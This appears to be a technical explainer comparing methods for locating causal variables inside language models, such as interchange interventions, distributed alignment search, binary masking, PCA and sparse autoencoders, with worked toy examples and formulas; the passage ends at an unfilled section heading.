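# Comparing methods for localizing causal variables in language models

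## What it means to locate a variable inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what neural networks do by studying the computations inside them. Much of this work is localization, which means finding the part of a model's internal activity that represents a particular variable. For example, when a language model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe", a researcher may suspect that the model computes the continent as a variable separate from the city's country and language. To show that they have found this variable, the researcher changes it so that the model answers "Asia" instead of "Europe" but still answers that the language of Paris is French.

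The continent in this example is a causal variable, a quantity in a hypothesised algorithm that the model supposedly computes and uses. Researchers have proposed several quite different ways of finding such variables, and some work better than others.

### Layers, hidden vectors and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models discussed here are transformers, which process every token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, for each token position. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared localization methods on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers. If every word of the Paris prompt is one token, the model computes 192 hidden vectors, or close to 800,000 numbers, before it outputs "Europe".

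Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which transforms the vector at a single position. Both add their output to a running total for the token, called the residual stream. Huang and colleagues treat the residual stream as a bottleneck and search only there, because everything the heads and MLPs contribute has to pass through it. They look at the last token of the city's name. Since the model processes text from left to right, the vector at "Paris" in the example prompt cannot depend on the later words, which determine whether the prompt asks for a continent or a language. If the model retrieves the city's continent and language at that position, it has to hold both in one vector.

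Researchers can measure and alter each of these numbers exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that people who study weather or economies would envy this access. But a human reader can't make sense of the numbers.

Most neurons (single coordinates of a hidden vector) are polysemantic, meaning that each helps represent several concepts, so we can't expect one neuron to stand for a city's continent and another for its language. Suppose a network had two neurons and stored a number *c* for the continent and a number *l* for the language, with *c* + *l* in the first neuron and *c* − *l* in the second. If Paris has *c* = 2 and *l* = 1, its neurons read 3 and 1. If Tokyo has *c* = 6 and *l* = 3, its neurons read 9 and 3. Copying Tokyo's first neuron into Paris gives 9 and 1, which decodes to *c* = 5 and *l* = 4, values that belong to neither city. The continent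 is stored along the direction in which both neurons increase equally. Giving Paris Tokyo's continent while keeping its own language means setting *c* to 6 and leaving *l* at 1, which changes the neurons to 7 and 5, neither of which is Tokyo's value.

In the toy network, rotating the axes is enough to give each concept its own coordinate. According to the linear representation hypothesis, such linear directions are also enough for analysing real networks. Geiger and colleagues think this hypothesis is too restrictive to build into the theory. They would rather settle the question by experiment, since some variables may need a non-linear map.

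### A hypothesis that makes predictions

Before researchers can look for a variable inside a language model, they have to state what the variable is supposed to do. They do this with a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables together with the rules that fix each variable's value from the others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program can be written in this form. The network can be too, and is then called the low-level causal model. It has many nodes and weights, while the high-level model has a few named quantities.

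*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses a small causal model for prompts about cities. Its first rule extracts the city and the requested attribute from the text. Three variables then hold the city's continent, country and language, and an output variable copies the requested one. For "Paris is in the continent of", the three variables are Europe, France and French, and the output is "Europe".

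Once the hypothesis is written down, we can change one of its variables and work out what the output would be. If we set the continent variable to Asia while the text still mentions Paris, the output becomes "Asia". If we do the same for "People in Paris speak", the output remains "French", because the output rule does not use the continent for that prompt. If the language model works in the same way, a matching change to its hidden vector should have the same two results. But it may well work differently. Mueller and colleagues warn that the concepts a language model uses need not be those a person would use for the task, and a network could in principle answer both prompts without a separable continent variable.

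The matching change is an interchange intervention. It takes two prompts. The base input is the one the model is completing, here "Paris is in the continent of". The counterfactual input supplies the replacement value, here "Tokyo is a large city". The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the Tokyo sentence and record the hidden vector at "Tokyo" in some chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the Paris prompt as far as the same layer.
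3. In the hidden vector at "Paris", replace the part that supposedly encodes the continent with the corresponding part of the Tokyo vector, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read off the next token.

"Asia" is evidence that the replaced part carries the continent. The Tokyo sentence neither asks about continents nor contains the word "Asia", so the answer has to come from something the model attached to Tokyo of its own accord. The researcher then repeats the swap on "People in Paris speak". "French" is the right result, and "Japanese" would mean that the replaced part carried the language along with the continent. (Huang and colleagues score the two demands separately, as Cause and Iso.)

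An interchange intervention takes the new value from another sentence, rather than adding noise or setting the numbers to zero, to avoid putting the network into a state that no input ever produces. Huang and colleagues observe that most conceivable interventions do produce such states, and a strange output from one is weak evidence about how the network ordinarily operates. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues point out that steering, which adds a fixed vector to push a model's output in some direction, can control a network through activations that play no part in its normal reasoning. Much of the literature calls the interchange intervention "activation patching", though some authors also use that term for adding noise and zeroing.

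It is easiest to see that the idea works when the right answer is known beforehand. Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand so that it would implement a particular algorithm. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches, and each occupies four neurons of the first hidden layer. With 81 possible inputs, there are 81 × 81 ways to swap one variable between a base and a counterfactual input, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. When a network of the same architecture instead learns the task from examples, nobody can read the algorithm off its weights, but a learned rotation of its hidden vector reveals it.

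### Three choices and a formula

Every localization method in these comparisons requires three choices: which hidden vector to examine, which coordinates to describe it in, and which of those coordinates belong to the variable. Mueller and colleagues describe the procedure this way, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a later competition in localizing variables, uses the same description.

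Researchers specify the hidden vector by its layer and token position, which in practice they find by searching. For the city prompts, Mueller and colleagues try the last token of the prompt and the last token of the city's name at every layer. The position can also depend on the input. In a multiple-choice question, the token of the correct option moves with the length of the question, so the search has to use that token's position in each question.

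The coordinates come from a featurizer, a function *F* that maps the hidden vector to a new list of numbers. *F* should be invertible so that, after the swap, the numbers can be converted back into a hidden vector and returned to the network. Rotations are exactly invertible, but sparse autoencoders are only approximately so because they don't reconstruct their input perfectly.

The feature, written Π, is the set of coordinates assigned to the variable. It can hold one coordinate or hundreds. With $h_b$ for the hidden vector on the base input and $h_c$ for the one on the counterfactual input, the intervention replaces $h_b$ by

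$$\tilde{h} = F^{-1}(\tilde{z}), \qquad \tilde{z}_i = \begin{cases} F(h_c)_i & \text{if } i \in \Pi \\ F(h_b)_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When *F* is a rotation the formula becomes simpler. Let the columns of a matrix *U* be the perpendicular unit directions that make up the feature. Then

$$\tilde{h} = h_b + UU^{\top}(h_c - h_b),$$

which takes the difference between the two vectors, keeps only the part lying along the feature, and adds it to the base. In the toy network the continent direction is (1, 1)/√2. The difference between Tokyo's (9, 3) and Paris's (3, 1) is (6, 2), its part along the continent direction is (4, 4), and the new vector is (7, 5), as before.

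### Scoring an intervention

One swap that yields "Asia" proves little, so the standard score aggregates over many. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level causal model predicts. For a variable *X* and a set *D* of base and counterfactual pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) \,\right],$$

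where $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the network's output on *b* after the swap, $\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the causal model's output on *b* with *X* set to its value on *c*, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If base and counterfactual are always the same sentence, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues remark. Mueller and colleagues drop every pair in which the model answers either prompt wrongly to begin with. For the city task this is no small cut, as Llama-3.1 8B gets 66.5% of the prompts right and Gemma-2 2B 70.5%. The scores therefore describe how the models succeed and are silent about how they fail.

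A low IIA can mean that the variable doesn't exist in the model, that it exists in a different hidden vector, or that the featurizer can't separate it from other variables. Researchers compare IIA scores with a full-vector baseline, which swaps the entire hidden vector. In the terms above, *F* leaves the vector unchanged and Π contains every coordinate. On the Paris prompts, a full swap at the city's name should change the continent to "Asia" and also the language to "Japanese". Mueller and colleagues balance their data so that half the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another, so a swap that carried over every attribute would score about 50%. A swap that had no effect would also score about 50%, because it would get all the "French" cases right and all the "Asia" cases wrong. The measured baseline score for the continent in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, is 48%.

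The full-vector baseline always succeeds at the last layer of the last token when the variable is the model's output, because the model reads its prediction from that vector. A high score there is therefore not evidence of disentangling. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which tests a new method on the MIB tasks, adds another baseline that uses a random subspace with as many dimensions as the learned one. This measures how much of a score comes just from swapping that many numbers.

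### Two places where supervision can enter

Methods differ most in how they use what the researcher already knows about the variable. That knowledge can help build the featurizer and choose among its coordinates. A method that builds its featurizer without any knowledge of continents, for example, still needs a way to find which coordinates relate to them. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat this alignment as a separate task for unsupervised methods, whereas supervised methods use knowledge of the variable from the start.

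This knowledge can take the form of labels or intervention targets. A label records that Paris is in Europe, and researchers can train a classifier on hidden vectors and labels without running the rest of the network. An intervention target is the output the model should produce after a swap, such as "Asia". To train on it, researchers perform the swap, run the remaining layers, and adjust the feature by gradient descent until the model outputs the right token.

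The methods in the comparisons are these:

| Method | How it builds the featurizer | How it chooses the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Full-vector baseline | Leaves the vector unchanged | Takes all of them |
| Binary masking (DBM) | Leaves the vector unchanged, so coordinates are neurons | Learns a mask from interventions |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Learns a rotation from interventions | Fixes the number in advance; the rotation does the rest |
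| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on labels | Takes the directions the classifier uses |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Finds the directions of greatest variation, without labels | Needs a classifier or a mask |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Learns a large dictionary that rebuilds activations from a few active entries, without labels | Needs a classifier or a mask |
| Supervised feature dictionary | Fits one vector to each value of each known attribute, from labels | Reads them off the labels |

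Huang and colleagues build their PCA and SAE featurizers without supervision, but they use labels to pick the coordinates for each attribute. They train a linear classifier on the attribute's labels and keep the coordinates with large weights. Their table of results lists the supervision of both methods as "None", which can mislead because it describes only how the featurizers are built. A gap between DAS and an SAE in their results could come from the coordinates, or from the fact that they trained DAS on interventions but selected the SAE's coordinates using labels. Mueller and colleagues choose among neurons, principal components and SAE entries with the same kind of mask, learned from interventions, so a gap between those three reflects the coordinates themselves.

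## Subspaces and masks learned from interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) and binary masking (DBM) both learn a feature from intervention targets, the outputs that the high-level causal model predicts after a variable's value is swapped. The language model's weights stay fixed, so training changes only the hypothesis about where the model represents the variable. DAS learns a subspace, while DBM learns which individual coordinates to include.

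### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to replace brute-force search. Earlier work assumed that each variable occupies its own group of neurons, and tested one group after another. A vector of 4,096 neurons has 2^4096 possible groups, and the variable may not match any of them.

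To run DAS, a researcher fixes a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions *k*. Training for the continent variable then goes as follows:

1. Start with *k* random directions in the space of hidden vectors, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the rest. These are the columns of a matrix *Q*.
2. Pick a base and a counterfactual prompt, and work out from the causal model what the output should be after the swap. For "Paris is in the continent of" and "Tokyo is a large city", it is "Asia".
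3. Run the language model on both prompts and record the hidden vectors $h_b$ and $h_c$ at the chosen layer and token.
4. Replace $h_b$ with the vector below and run the remaining layers.

$$\tilde{h} = h_b + QQ^{\top}(h_c - h_b)$$

5. Compare the model's next-token probabilities with the expected output, which gives a loss.
6. Trace the loss back through the remaining layers to *Q*, and turn the directions slightly so that the loss falls.
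7. Repeat with other pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

The swap is the formula already given for rotations, except that *Q* now comes from training.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the expected one. For *N* pairs with expected outputs $y_i$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}(Q) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_Q(y_i \mid b_i, c_i),$$

where $p_Q$ is the probability that the model gives to $y_i$ after the swap. If "Asia" gets a probability of 0.2, the pair adds 1.61 to the sum, and if it gets 0.9, the pair adds 0.11. IIA itself would be a poor training signal. It only counts whether the model outputs the right answer, and a tiny turn of the subspace usually leaves that count where it was.

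The directions have to stay perpendicular and of unit length during training, or $QQ^{\top}$ would stretch the difference between the vectors as well as select part of it. Standard software such as PyTorch can parametrize *Q* so that it always meets these conditions, so ordinary gradient descent works. Geiger and colleagues trained a full rotation of the hidden vector and assigned a fixed number of its coordinates to each variable. Both Huang and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues fit only the *k* directions that the swap uses, which takes much less computation.

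The individual columns of *Q* have no meaning, because rotating them within the subspace leaves $QQ^{\top}$ unchanged, and therefore the swap and the loss as well. DAS may locate a 128-dimensional subspace for the continent without yielding 128 interpretable directions.

### A direction that no set of neurons can replace

A network small enough to check by hand shows what the rotation adds. Geiger and colleagues use one with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs True only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

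$$H_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

The output is $H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$, and a positive value means True. The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so they rotate the input by that angle. The hypothesis is that the network keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate variables and then combines them.

Suppose we want to swap the variable for $x_1$. The base input is (0, 1), for which the hidden vector is (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.20, or False. If the counterfactual input has $x_1 = 1$, the swap should produce True, whatever the counterfactual's $x_2$ is. The table gives the network's output for both such inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 0). The last column shows the number of correct answers over all 16 combinations of base and counterfactual.

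| What the intervention swaps | Output with counterfactual (1, 1) | Output with counterfactual (1, 0) | Correct out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.20 | −1.20 | 12 |
| $H_1$ | −0.26 | 0.08 | 15 |
| $H_2$ | −0.86 | −1.80 | 11 |
| Both neurons | 0.08 | −0.52 | 12 |
| The direction (0.94, 0.34) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 16 |

No set of neurons works for both cases. Swapping $H_1$ alone fails for (1, 1) because $H_2$ also carries part of $x_1$. Swapping both neurons transfers all of $x_1$ but also transfers the counterfactual's $x_2$, which gives the wrong result for (1, 0). When only $x_1$ changes, the hidden vector moves along the direction (0.94, 0.34). For the counterfactual (1, 0), the two hidden vectors differ by (1.28, −0.60). The component of that difference along the direction is (0.94, 0.34), so swapping only that component gives (0.60, 1.28), exactly what the network computes for the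 input (1, 1).

DAS with *k* = 1 can find this direction. Suppose it starts on the axis of $H_1$, where the swap with (1, 1) gives −0.26. Turning the direction towards $H_2$ raises that output, which becomes positive at about 14 degrees. All 16 combinations are then correct until about 23 degrees, when other pairs begin to fail. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't determine the direction exactly, even with two neurons. A high IIA is also weak evidence here, including for the individual neurons, because making no swap is already right for 12 of the 16 combinations.

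Trained networks show the same difference. On the task of judging whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA with DAS in one setting, measured on the training pairs. A search over blocks of adjacent neurons reached 60% at best, and the set of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. (The search did not cover every possible set, so some scattered group of neurons might have done better.)

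A perfect score may not show what a subspace encodes. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then learned another rotation inside that subspace, which split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace therefore seems to encode the two words rather than the relation between them, which later layers can compute from the words. A similar attempt to split the subspace in the object-matching network did no better than chance, so that subspace appears to encode whether the objects match.

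### How many dimensions to swap

Gradient descent rotates the subspace but cannot change its dimension, *k*. If *k* is too small, the subspace captures only part of the variable, as with $H_1$ above, and if *k* is too large, it can include other variables too. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions for each attribute and kept the size that scored best on a validation set. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) likewise trains a separate rotation for each candidate size and keeps the best one.

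Mueller and colleagues fixed the subspace sizes in advance. They used 16 dimensions for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, an eighth of the hidden vector for a city's attribute, and half of the vector for the letter of the answer. They argue that the letter needs more dimensions because the representation of a token itself takes up many.

Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), also finds the size of the subspace during training. It learns a complete rotation together with a boundary, and swaps the rotated coordinates on one side of the boundary. The boundary is blurred at first, so coordinates near it are partly swapped and the loss has a gradient with respect to the boundary's position. The blur shrinks as training goes on, and for evaluation each coordinate is either swapped or not. Plain DAS would in principle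 need 1,024 training runs to test every size for a vector of 1,024 numbers. In practice people test a few sizes and may miss the right one.

Wu and colleagues applied DAS to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked for "Yes" if the amount fell within the range. They compared several algorithms that solve the task. Two of them check the amount against the boundaries of the range, and IIA for these reached or exceeded Alpaca's task accuracy of 85%. For two others, one of which measures the distance from the midpoint of the range, IIA peaked at about 72%. This is weak support, since a random rotation scores about 60% on those two. Researchers have to propose the algorithms themselves, but DAS can help them distinguish between algorithms that give identical answers on every ordinary prompt.

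*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable invertible map, not only a rotation.

### Binary masking

DBM keeps the coordinates as they are and learns which to swap. A yes-or-no choice has no gradient, so training replaces it with a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1. Each coordinate *i* has one learnable number $m_i$, and its gate is

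$$g_i = \sigma(m_i / T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i/T}}.$$

The intervention mixes the two hidden vectors according to the gates:

$$\tilde{h}_i = (1 - g_i)\,h_{b,i} + g_i\,h_{c,i}.$$

A gate of 0 keeps the Paris value, a gate of 1 takes the Tokyo value, and a gate of 0.5 gives the average. An average of Paris and Tokyo may be a state the model never enters on its own, so training has to push the gates toward 0 or 1, which it does by lowering the temperature *T*. With $m_i = 0.05$, the gate is 0.51 at a temperature of 1 but 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01. With $m_i = -0.05$, it falls from 0.49 to 0.01. Mueller and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training, and Huang and colleagues lower it from 0.01 to 0.0000001.

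Otherwise a training step resembles one of DAS, but Huang and colleagues add a penalty to keep the mask small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DBM}}(m) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_m(y_i \mid b_i, c_i) + \lambda \sum_{j} |m_j|.$$

The penalty pulls every $m_j$ towards zero, where the gate is only half open. After training, a threshold keeps only the coordinates whose gates are almost fully open. A coordinate therefore becomes part of the feature if swapping it improves the output enough to outweigh the penalty. Huang and colleagues found that a λ of around 0.001 worked best.

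Learned masks are older than their use with interchange interventions. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) learned masks for an LSTM, a type of language model that predates transformers. They looked for neurons that determine whether the model predicts a singular or a plural verb. Changing about five of its 1,300 hidden units reversed the prediction in 89% of cases. They learned the units' new values along with the mask instead of taking them from a counterfactual prompt, so the result shows that these units can control the verb's number but is weaker evidence about what they ordinarily encode.

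DBM can also gate features other than neurons, such as principal components or sparse autoencoder latents. A featurizer turns the hidden vector into these features, and DBM puts a gate on each one, mixes the two sets of values and converts the result back. Mueller and colleagues use DBM this way to keep the selection step the same for neurons, components and latents.

Comparing DAS with DBM on neurons is less even. Every set of neurons defines a subspace whose directions lie along the neurons' axes, so DAS can in principle match any mask of the same size. The same is true of principal components, which are also perpendicular directions. If DBM still does better, either DAS had the wrong *k*, or its training got stuck or overfitted. Training can get stuck, which is why Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS from three random starting points and reported the best result.

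### Training a feature to leave other attributes alone

Huang and colleagues apply the losses above only to prompts that test the attribute the swap is supposed to change. Swapping the entire hidden vector at "Paris" would produce "Asia", and so would swapping a subspace that carries both the continent and the language, so the loss does not favour a subspace that carries the continent alone. DBM's penalty favours small masks, but a small mask can still contain neurons that encode several attributes.

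Huang and colleagues therefore add prompts on which the swap should change nothing. In their multi-task versions, called MDAS and MDBM, training on the continent includes prompts such as "People in Paris speak". After the continent feature takes its value from Tokyo, the expected output is still "French". Let *A* be the target attribute and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all attributes. The combined loss is

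$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}$ is the cross-entropy against the counterfactual city's value on prompts about *A*. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*)$ is the cross-entropy against the base city's value on prompts about another attribute $A^*$. Cities in the data have six attributes, so the Iso terms for the other five are each weighted by one fifth and have the same total weight as the Cause term. MDAS uses the combined loss to train the directions in *Q*, and MDBM uses it to train the gates. MDBM generally works better without the sparsity penalty, because swapping unnecessary coordinates already raises the Iso terms.

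When the target is the country, the combined loss rewards a subspace that changes Paris's country to Japan but keeps its continent as Europe, a combination no city has. If the model derives the continent from the country in later layers, there may be no subspace at this position that satisfies both parts of the loss.

Papers also use the name "DAS" for different training procedures. Mueller and colleagues take their expected outputs from the causal model described earlier, which leaves the answer unchanged when the prompt asks about an attribute other than the target. Their DAS and DBM are therefore trained with much the same information about isolation as MDAS and MDBM, and they use no sparsity penalty. Scores for plain DAS on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

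### Data, settings and parameters

All these methods need pairs of prompts, the output expected after each swap, and access to the model's activations and gradients. For cities, the researcher also needs the value of each attribute for each city. MDAS and MDBM also require a list of the other attributes to protect, and the loss does not protect any attribute missing from that list.

Pairs are easy to generate once the labels exist, since 400 cities give 159,600 ordered pairs. Choosing informative pairs takes more care. A pair of European cities is of little use for locating the continent variable, because the answer should be "Europe" both before and after the swap.

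The choice of pairs also determines which variable the method finds. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, with D correct, and the counterfactual labels them P to S, with Q correct. If the target is the position of the correct option, the expected output is "B", the label in the base's second place. If the target is the answer letter, the expected output is "Q". If both questions used the letters A to D, the expected output would be "B" for either target, so training on such pairs could not separate the two variables. Mueller and colleagues therefore vary positions and letters both separately and together.

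The number of values to fit differs enormously. For a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, the requirements are these:

| Method | Training pairs | Settings to choose | Values to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, fitting *k* directions | Pairs on which the target should change | Layer, token, *k* | 4,096 × *k*: 131,072 for *k* = 32, 524,288 for *k* = 128, 2,097,152 for *k* = 512 |
| DAS, fitting a full rotation | The same | Layer, token, *k* | 16,777,216 |
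| Boundless DAS | The same | Layer, token, schedule for the blur | 16,777,216 and the boundaries |
| DBM on neurons | The same | Layer, token, λ, temperature schedule, threshold | 4,096 |
| MDAS | The same, plus pairs on which other attributes should stay | As for DAS | As for DAS |
| MDBM | The same, plus pairs on which other attributes should stay | As for DBM, usually with λ = 0 | 4,096 |

The counts for DAS slightly overstate its freedom, because the directions must stay perpendicular and only the subspace they span matters. A subspace of 128 dimensions has 507,904 free parameters, still more than a hundred times as many as a mask, and DAS sometimes has to fit them from few examples. Mueller and colleagues train on about 30,000 examples for cities but only about 300 for their simple multiple-choice questions. For those questions, the subspace for the answer letter has half as many dimensions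 as the hidden vector, so with a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, DAS fits about 8.4 million values. With so few examples, only the score on unseen pairs counts as evidence.

Time is a smaller obstacle for a single run. Huang and colleagues needed about 50 seconds per 1,000 examples for DAS with 128 dimensions and about 35 seconds for DBM, using one graphics card. Most of the time goes to repeated runs. Trying four sizes at each of the 32 layers of Llama2-7B takes 128 runs for one attribute at one token position.

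## Principal components and sparse autoencoders

Unlike DAS and DBM, principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) build their coordinates from hidden vectors without any information about continents or languages. The researcher then has to work out which coordinates, if any, carry the variable.

### Directions of greatest variation

PCA starts from a sample of hidden vectors, for example the vectors at the city's name in many prompts. It subtracts their mean and finds the direction along which they vary most, which is the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest variation among those perpendicular to the first, and so on, until there are as many components as neurons. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the sample, component *j* is

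$$p_j = \arg\max_{p} \; p^{\top}\Sigma\, p \quad \text{with } \lVert p \rVert = 1 \text{ and } p \perp p_1, \dots, p_{j-1}.$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of Σ, so software can compute them directly, without gradient descent.

If the principal components are the columns of a matrix *P*, the featurizer is $F(h) = P^{\top}h$ and its inverse is $F^{-1}(z) = Pz$. The columns are perpendicular, have length 1, and there are as many of them as neurons, so $PP^{\top}$ is the identity matrix and applying $F$ and then $F^{-1}$ returns the original vector up to rounding. An intervention keeps all the components and swaps only the chosen ones, whereas compression with PCA keeps only the first few and discards the rest. The intervention therefore uses the same formula as DAS, with columns of *P* in place of learned directions.

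Nothing in this procedure ties a component to a variable. In the toy network, whose neurons hold *c* + *l* and *c* − *l*, the result depends on which cities are in the sample:

- If *c* varies more than *l* and the two are uncorrelated, the first component is the continent direction (1, 1)/√2, which is the right answer.
- If they vary equally and tend to rise together, the components are the two neurons themselves, and swapping either one mixes continent and language.
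- If the sample contains only Paris and Tokyo, all the variation lies along their difference, (6, 2), so swapping the first component transfers both attributes at once.

The network is the same in all three cases. In a real model, the vectors may also vary widely along a direction that does not affect the answer, and a variable the model uses may account for very little of the variation.

PCA also needs plenty of data. A sample of 100 vectors varies along at most 99 directions, so if each vector has 4,096 numbers, the other 3,997 components are arbitrary. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA does very poorly on their simple multiple-choice questions because there are too few examples.

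### A dictionary larger than the vector

A rotation of 4,096 neurons gives 4,096 directions, and a language model may well represent more concepts than that. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the superposition hypothesis that networks store extra concepts in directions that are not perpendicular to each other. Such directions interfere, but the interference does little harm if only a few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions.

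An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns a hidden vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from *z*:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

Each entry of *z* is the activation of one latent, and $d_i$ is that latent's vector in the dictionary. The function σ sets most activations to zero, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ is a sum of relatively few dictionary vectors. For "Paris", these might include one for European cities and one for capitals.

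In early SAEs, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes every activation, which pushes the SAE to use few latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that this penalty also makes the activations of those latents too small. Suppose *h* is *a* times one dictionary vector of length 1, and the corresponding latent has activation *z*. The loss is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the reconstruction falls short by λ/2.

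Gao and colleagues instead keep the *k* largest activations and set the rest to zero. This top-k rule fixes the number of active latents, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves activations above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token, and the penalty applies to that number rather than to the size of the activations. More recent work on such rules includes *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which compares a new SAE variant with JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B at three dictionary sizes.

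None of these losses depends on a causal variable, so neither PCA nor an SAE is optimized to give the continent its own coordinate. Because an SAE's activations cannot be negative and are mostly zero, it may have one latent for European cities and another for Asian cities, whereas a rotation could encode the continent in the value of a single coordinate. With the two latents, a swap that changes Paris's continent to Asia has to turn the European latent off and the Asian latent on.

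### The dictionaries used in the comparisons

Huang and colleagues trained their own SAEs on sentences that mention the cities and other entities in their data. Mueller and colleagues used two public collections of SAEs trained on general text. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides them for Llama-3.1 8B.

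| Dictionaries | Language model | Latents in each | Sparsity rule | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Llama2-7B | 16,384 | ReLU with an L1 penalty | 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, such as cities |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | 16,384 to about 1 million | JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents | 4 to 16 billion tokens similar to Gemma's own training text |
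| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1 8B | 32,768 or 131,072 | Top-k in training, a threshold afterwards | SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers |

Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs with more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Few research groups could repeat this for another model, which is presumably why Mueller and colleagues report no SAE scores for Qwen-2.5, one of the other models they study.

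The number of latents can overstate a dictionary's real size, because some latents permanently stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found this in as many as 90% of latents without countermeasures. With countermeasures, it affected only 7% in their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents.

The threshold that He and colleagues apply after training matters for interventions. Under the top-k rule, a latent can be zero just because other latents are stronger. If this happened to the latent for Asian cities on the Tokyo prompt, a swap would erase Paris's continent without adding Asia. With a threshold, whether a latent is active no longer depends on how strong the others are.

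### Swapping latents

The SAE version of an interchange intervention encodes both hidden vectors, changes some latents, and decodes the result:

1. Record the hidden vectors $h_c$ at "Tokyo" and $h_b$ at "Paris" as before, and encode them as $z_c$ and $z_b$.
2. In $z_b$, replace the latents chosen for the continent with their values in $z_c$. The other latents keep their Paris values.
3. Decode the edited list into a hidden vector.
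4. Put this vector in place of $h_b$, with or without a correction for the SAE's reconstruction error, and run the remaining layers.

The correction is necessary because decoding $z_b$ does not return $h_b$ exactly, even if the swap changes no latents at all. The difference is the reconstruction error, $e_b = h_b - \hat{h}_b$. Huang and colleagues drop it. With Π as the set of chosen latents, their intervention gives

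$$\tilde{h}_{\text{drop}} = \hat{h}_b + \sum_{i \in \Pi} (z_{c,i} - z_{b,i})\, d_i.$$

Mueller and colleagues add the base input's error back, which replaces the rebuilt vector by the original one:

$$\tilde{h}_{\text{add}} = h_b + \sum_{i \in \Pi} (z_{c,i} - z_{b,i})\, d_i.$$

Cunningham and colleagues also use this second formula. Like the formula for DAS, it starts from the original base vector and adds only the change in the feature.

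### What happens to the reconstruction error

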